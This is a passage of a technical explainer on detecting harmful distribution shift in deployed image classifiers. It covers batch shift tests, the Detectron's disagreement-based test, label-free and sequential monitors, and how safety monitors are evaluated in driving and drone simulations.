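Averaging the scores has the same weakness. If neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further frame, an average over 100 frames is only as precise as one over about six independent frames. Engineers should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on whole windows of held-out video rather than calculate it from the single-frame rate. A window also takes time to fill, during which a car can travel 30 metres every second.

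### Testing a batch for shift

A batch test compares all the scores in a window with those of a reference set, instead of counting high scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 80% of the reference images but 45% of the new ones score below 0.2, the largest gap is at least 0.35. With a very large reference set and independent images, the gap must reach about 0.33 to be significant at the 5% level for a window of 16 images, and about 0.17 for a window of 64.

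Other batch tests use more of what the network computes. Black box shift detection runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class probability and adjusts for the number of tests. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are between the sets. A classifier two-sample test trains a separate network on half the data to tell new images from old ones, then checks whether that network does better than guessing on the other half.

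Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared batch tests with single-image scores in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on the same classes in another, where a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Single-image scores separated the two collections only moderately, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77. Batch tests used windows of 16, 32 and 64 images and generally detected more shifts as the windows grew. One test had consistently high detection rates even with 16 images, while another missed most shifts at small sizes. These rates cover only shifted windows, so they don't show how often each test flags normal ones. The study's timings also exclude the time needed to collect images. A drone that takes one photograph a second needs over a minute to fill a window of 64.

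A batch test can also correctly detect a shift that does no harm. Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, describes a simple network that classified nearly all handwritten digits correctly with or without an obvious change, the blacking out of the image corners. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) likewise found that detected shifts in tissue images did not always make a model worse. Engineers often monitor the inputs anyway, because labels arrive late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the link between such input measurements and actual performance loss as weak.

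### The Detectron

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces the Detectron, a test for shifts that matter to a particular network. Much like Rosenfeld and Garg's critic, the new classifiers it trains agree with the original network on its training data but disagree with it on the new batch. Disagreeing is easier on images unlike the training data, because training constrains the answers less there.

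Let f(x) be the original network's class for image x, and gₖ(x) the probability that a new classifier gives to class k. For each new image, the disagreement loss is

d(x) = −[1/(K − 1)] Σ ln gₖ(x), summed over every class k except f(x)

where K is the number of classes. Suppose the original network's answer is "truck". If the new classifier outputs 0.90 for truck and 0.05 each for car and cyclist, d is 3.00. If it outputs 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49, d is only 0.71.

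The total loss, apart from a constant factor, is

loss = Σ over training images of −ln g_y(x) + λ Σ over new images of d(x)

With n new images, λ is 1/(n + 1), so that disagreeing on all of them counts for less than agreeing on one training image. With 50 new images, for example, each disagreement is worth 1/51 of a point, or 50/51 in total, while agreement on one training image is worth 1 point. The classifier should therefore disagree with the original only where doing so does not harm its performance on the training data.

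The full test has five steps:

1. Train a copy of the original network with this loss.
2. Remove the new images on which it now disagrees with the original, and train another copy on the rest, up to a total of five.
3. Record the share of the batch removed, which is the disagreement rate.
4. Repeat the procedure 100 times with held-out normal images, using the same number of images each time.
5. Raise the alarm if the new batch's disagreement rate is above the 95th percentile of those 100 runs.

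The classifiers may memorize the images they are meant to contradict. Step 4 accounts for this, since the classifiers can memorize normal images in the same way. Step 4 also lets the test use every image in a small batch, rather than reserving half to check the result. A second version of the test compares the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions instead of the disagreement rate.

The table gives the share of 100 shifted batches that each method detected, with the false-alarm rate set to 5%. The shifted images are CIFAR-10.1's new photographs and Camelyon17's tissue images from another hospital.

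| Method | CIFAR-10.1: 10 images | 20 | 50 | Camelyon17: 10 images | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 7% | 5% | 12% | 16% | 38% | 87% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3% | 4% | 4% | 11% | 59% | 59% |
| MMD with learned features | 24% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 62% | 69% |
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 23% | 40% | 74% | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 33% | 52% | 68% | 14% | 26% | 82% |
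| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 54% | 83% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 56% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Random guessing would detect 5% of shifted batches. On Camelyon17, an ordinary ensemble, whose networks disagree because of their different random seeds, did little better, while the Detectron detected almost every shifted batch of only ten images. Training networks to disagree can therefore reveal a shift that differences in random seeds do not. On CIFAR-10.1 the Detectron's advantage was smaller, 83% against 74%, and with only 100 batches that gap could be due to chance.

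Both shifts lowered accuracy, from 87% to 77% on CIFAR-10.1 and from 93% to 81% on Camelyon17. The results are good evidence that the Detectron detects harmful shifts in small samples, but they don't show how well it ignores harmless ones.

### Where the Detectron fails

Too much training ruins the test, because a large network can eventually learn to disagree with the original on every image, normal or shifted, so that both disagreement rates approach 100%. Ginsberg and colleagues stopped training if accuracy on normal data fell by more than 5%. As a rough guide, they suggest stopping when disagreement on normal images reaches about 50%.

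The test can also fail when the classifiers are too simple or too flexible. If the true boundary between two classes is curved but the classifiers can draw only straight lines, there may be no second line that fits the training data and gives different answers on the new images. The test then misses a shift that causes errors. Very flexible classifiers can disagree even on images close to the training data, so the test may flag a shift that the original network would have handled well.

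Like an ordinary ensemble, the Detectron can miss shared mistakes. If the networks can't tell vans on motorways from trucks, a classifier can't disagree with the original on the vans without also misclassifying the trucks.

Running the test repeatedly increases the number of false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 5% per test, one test a minute gives an average of three false alarms an hour.

Later work has changed the loss. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that with more than two classes, minimizing the Detectron's loss can fail to maximize disagreement. If a kind of image counts half as much in the training data, after weighting, as in the new batch, the classifier should disagree with the original on it. But with ten classes, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives the original's predicted class a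 probability of 0.33 and each of the other nine 0.07, so it still agrees with the original.

Their replacement for d(x) is −ln[1 − g_f(x)], where g_f(x) is the probability the classifier gives to the original's class. With this loss, the classifier can put the remaining 0.67 on a single class and so disagree with the original. Marchant and colleagues present a proof that minimizing this loss maximizes disagreement. In this example, however, the loss only permits disagreement, because splitting the 0.67 evenly over the other nine classes gives the same loss and leaves the original's class with the highest probability.

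The new loss still worked better in practice. On heart-disease records with five levels of severity, it raised the AUROC for detecting a shift from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 records, and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20. Those tests used decision trees, so they do not show how large the gain would be for vision networks. The Camelyon17 results would not change, because that dataset has only two classes and the two losses are identical in that case.

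### Monitoring without retraining

The Detectron needs the training data and a new round of training for each batch, which may be impractical in a car or forbidden in a hospital. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, avoid both with a method called D3M. They train the network with a last layer that outputs a range of plausible logits for each image instead of one set. For each batch, D3M draws many sets of logits, samples a label from the resulting probabilities each time, and compares these labels with the network's usual predictions. The batch's score is the highest disagreement rate across the draws. D3M raises an alarm if this score exceeds a high percentile of the scores from held-out normal batches.

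D3M detected 40%, 45% and 74% of CIFAR-10.1 batches of 10, 20 and 50 images, and 89%, 93% and 99% of Camelyon17 batches of the same sizes. These rates are close to the Detectron's but varied more between runs. The comparison may also favour D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues give their significance level as 10%, yet their figures for the Detectron match those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%.

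D3M samples labels at random, so an ambiguous image can produce disagreement even if every draw gives the same logits. D3M's score therefore reflects total uncertainty.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a harmless shift, using hospital records. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was applied to a different mix of ages, its accuracy fell and D3M flagged the change. The image tests lack this kind of comparison between harmless and harmful shifts.

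D3M still judges one batch at a time, and nobody knows in advance how many images it will take to reveal a shift. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, instead monitor a continuous stream. They train a second network to predict the first network's errors, and use labelled data to set the threshold for flagging an image so that most flagged images have high errors. The monitor tracks the share of images flagged since the start. It raises an alarm when a cautious low estimate of the share with high errors exceeds a cautious high estimate of the normal level.

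This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs, as long as flagged images with low errors don't become more common than they were in the labelled data. Fog could violate this condition if the second network predicted errors on foggy images that the first network got right. The method also assumes that images are independent, so it doesn't strictly apply to consecutive video frames.

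Amoukou and colleagues tested it on CelebA, where classifiers do badly on blond men. After about 5,000 ordinary photographs, they added many more blond men to the stream. The second network predicted errors only roughly, but the monitor behaved much as it would have with the true errors. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors raised its alarm much later.

A count that runs from the start of monitoring can react slowly. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of normal images and 30% of foggy ones. After 100,000 normal images and 5,000 foggy ones, the overall share of flagged images is only 6.2%. Restarting the count for each drive would speed up detection, but each restart would add a new chance of a false alarm.

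A few true labels can replace the condition about flagged images. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have another model label the new images and correct its mistakes with a small labelled sample:

estimated error = error against the model's labels on unlabelled images + (true error − error against the model's labels) on labelled images

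Suppose the network disagrees with the other model's labels on 12% of 1,000 unlabelled images. On 50 labelled images, it disagrees with the model's labels on 14% and with the true labels on 20%. The network's estimated error on the unlabelled images is then 12% + (20% − 14%) = 18%. This estimate is right on average however bad the other model's labels are, though worse labels make it less precise. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms without assuming anything about the quality of those labels. They argue that monitors that use no labels need assumptions that are hard to check.

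### Errors prevented and availability lost

An alarm is useful only if the response to it prevents harm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose judging the monitor together with the system it controls, using three quantities:

- Safety gain is the amount of harm that the monitor prevents.
- Residual hazard is the harm that remains compared with perfect perception.
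- Availability cost is the amount of useful operation lost because of the monitor.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the harm the network would cause without a monitor. A monitor that permanently stopped the car would have a high safety gain, but its availability cost would show that it was useless.

They tested this in CARLA with a car that brakes when its object detector finds a pedestrian in its path. The monitor was not an ensemble. It looked for low contrast and for boxes that appeared implausibly between frames, and it stopped the car when it found either. The researchers ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare. A second case involved a drone choosing a place for an emergency landing. They scored each monitor first on the network's errors and then on what happened to the whole system:

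| Case and method of scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, errors in each image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car, accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone, each possible landing zone | 0.805 | 0.195 | – |
| Drone, zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | – |

On individual images, the car's monitor caught about three quarters of the errors with few false alarms. But it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's running time by 80%. A single false alarm ended a run, and each run had up to 220 frames. Even if each frame had only a 1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the other frames, only 11% of 220-frame runs would finish without one.

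The exact figures are only a rough guide. An accident rate of 15% in 53 runs is about eight accidents, so the monitor prevented about four. The simulation also assumed that the car stopped instantly and never restarted, which exaggerates the loss of availability. A monitor that slowed the car or alerted a driver would reduce availability less, although it might also prevent fewer accidents.

In the drone case, false alarms affected safety. If the monitor rejected a safe landing zone and no other was available, the drone stopped its motors and came down by parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard measured for each landing zone separately, but only about a third of the hazard measured for the final choice.

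An alarm may also harm particular groups of people. Ginsberg and colleagues report that the Detectron quickly raised an alarm when a model trained on light-skinned celebrities was given photographs of people with darker skin. They warn that if a medical model passes such a test at some hospitals but not at another, patients at the hospital left without the model may receive worse care.
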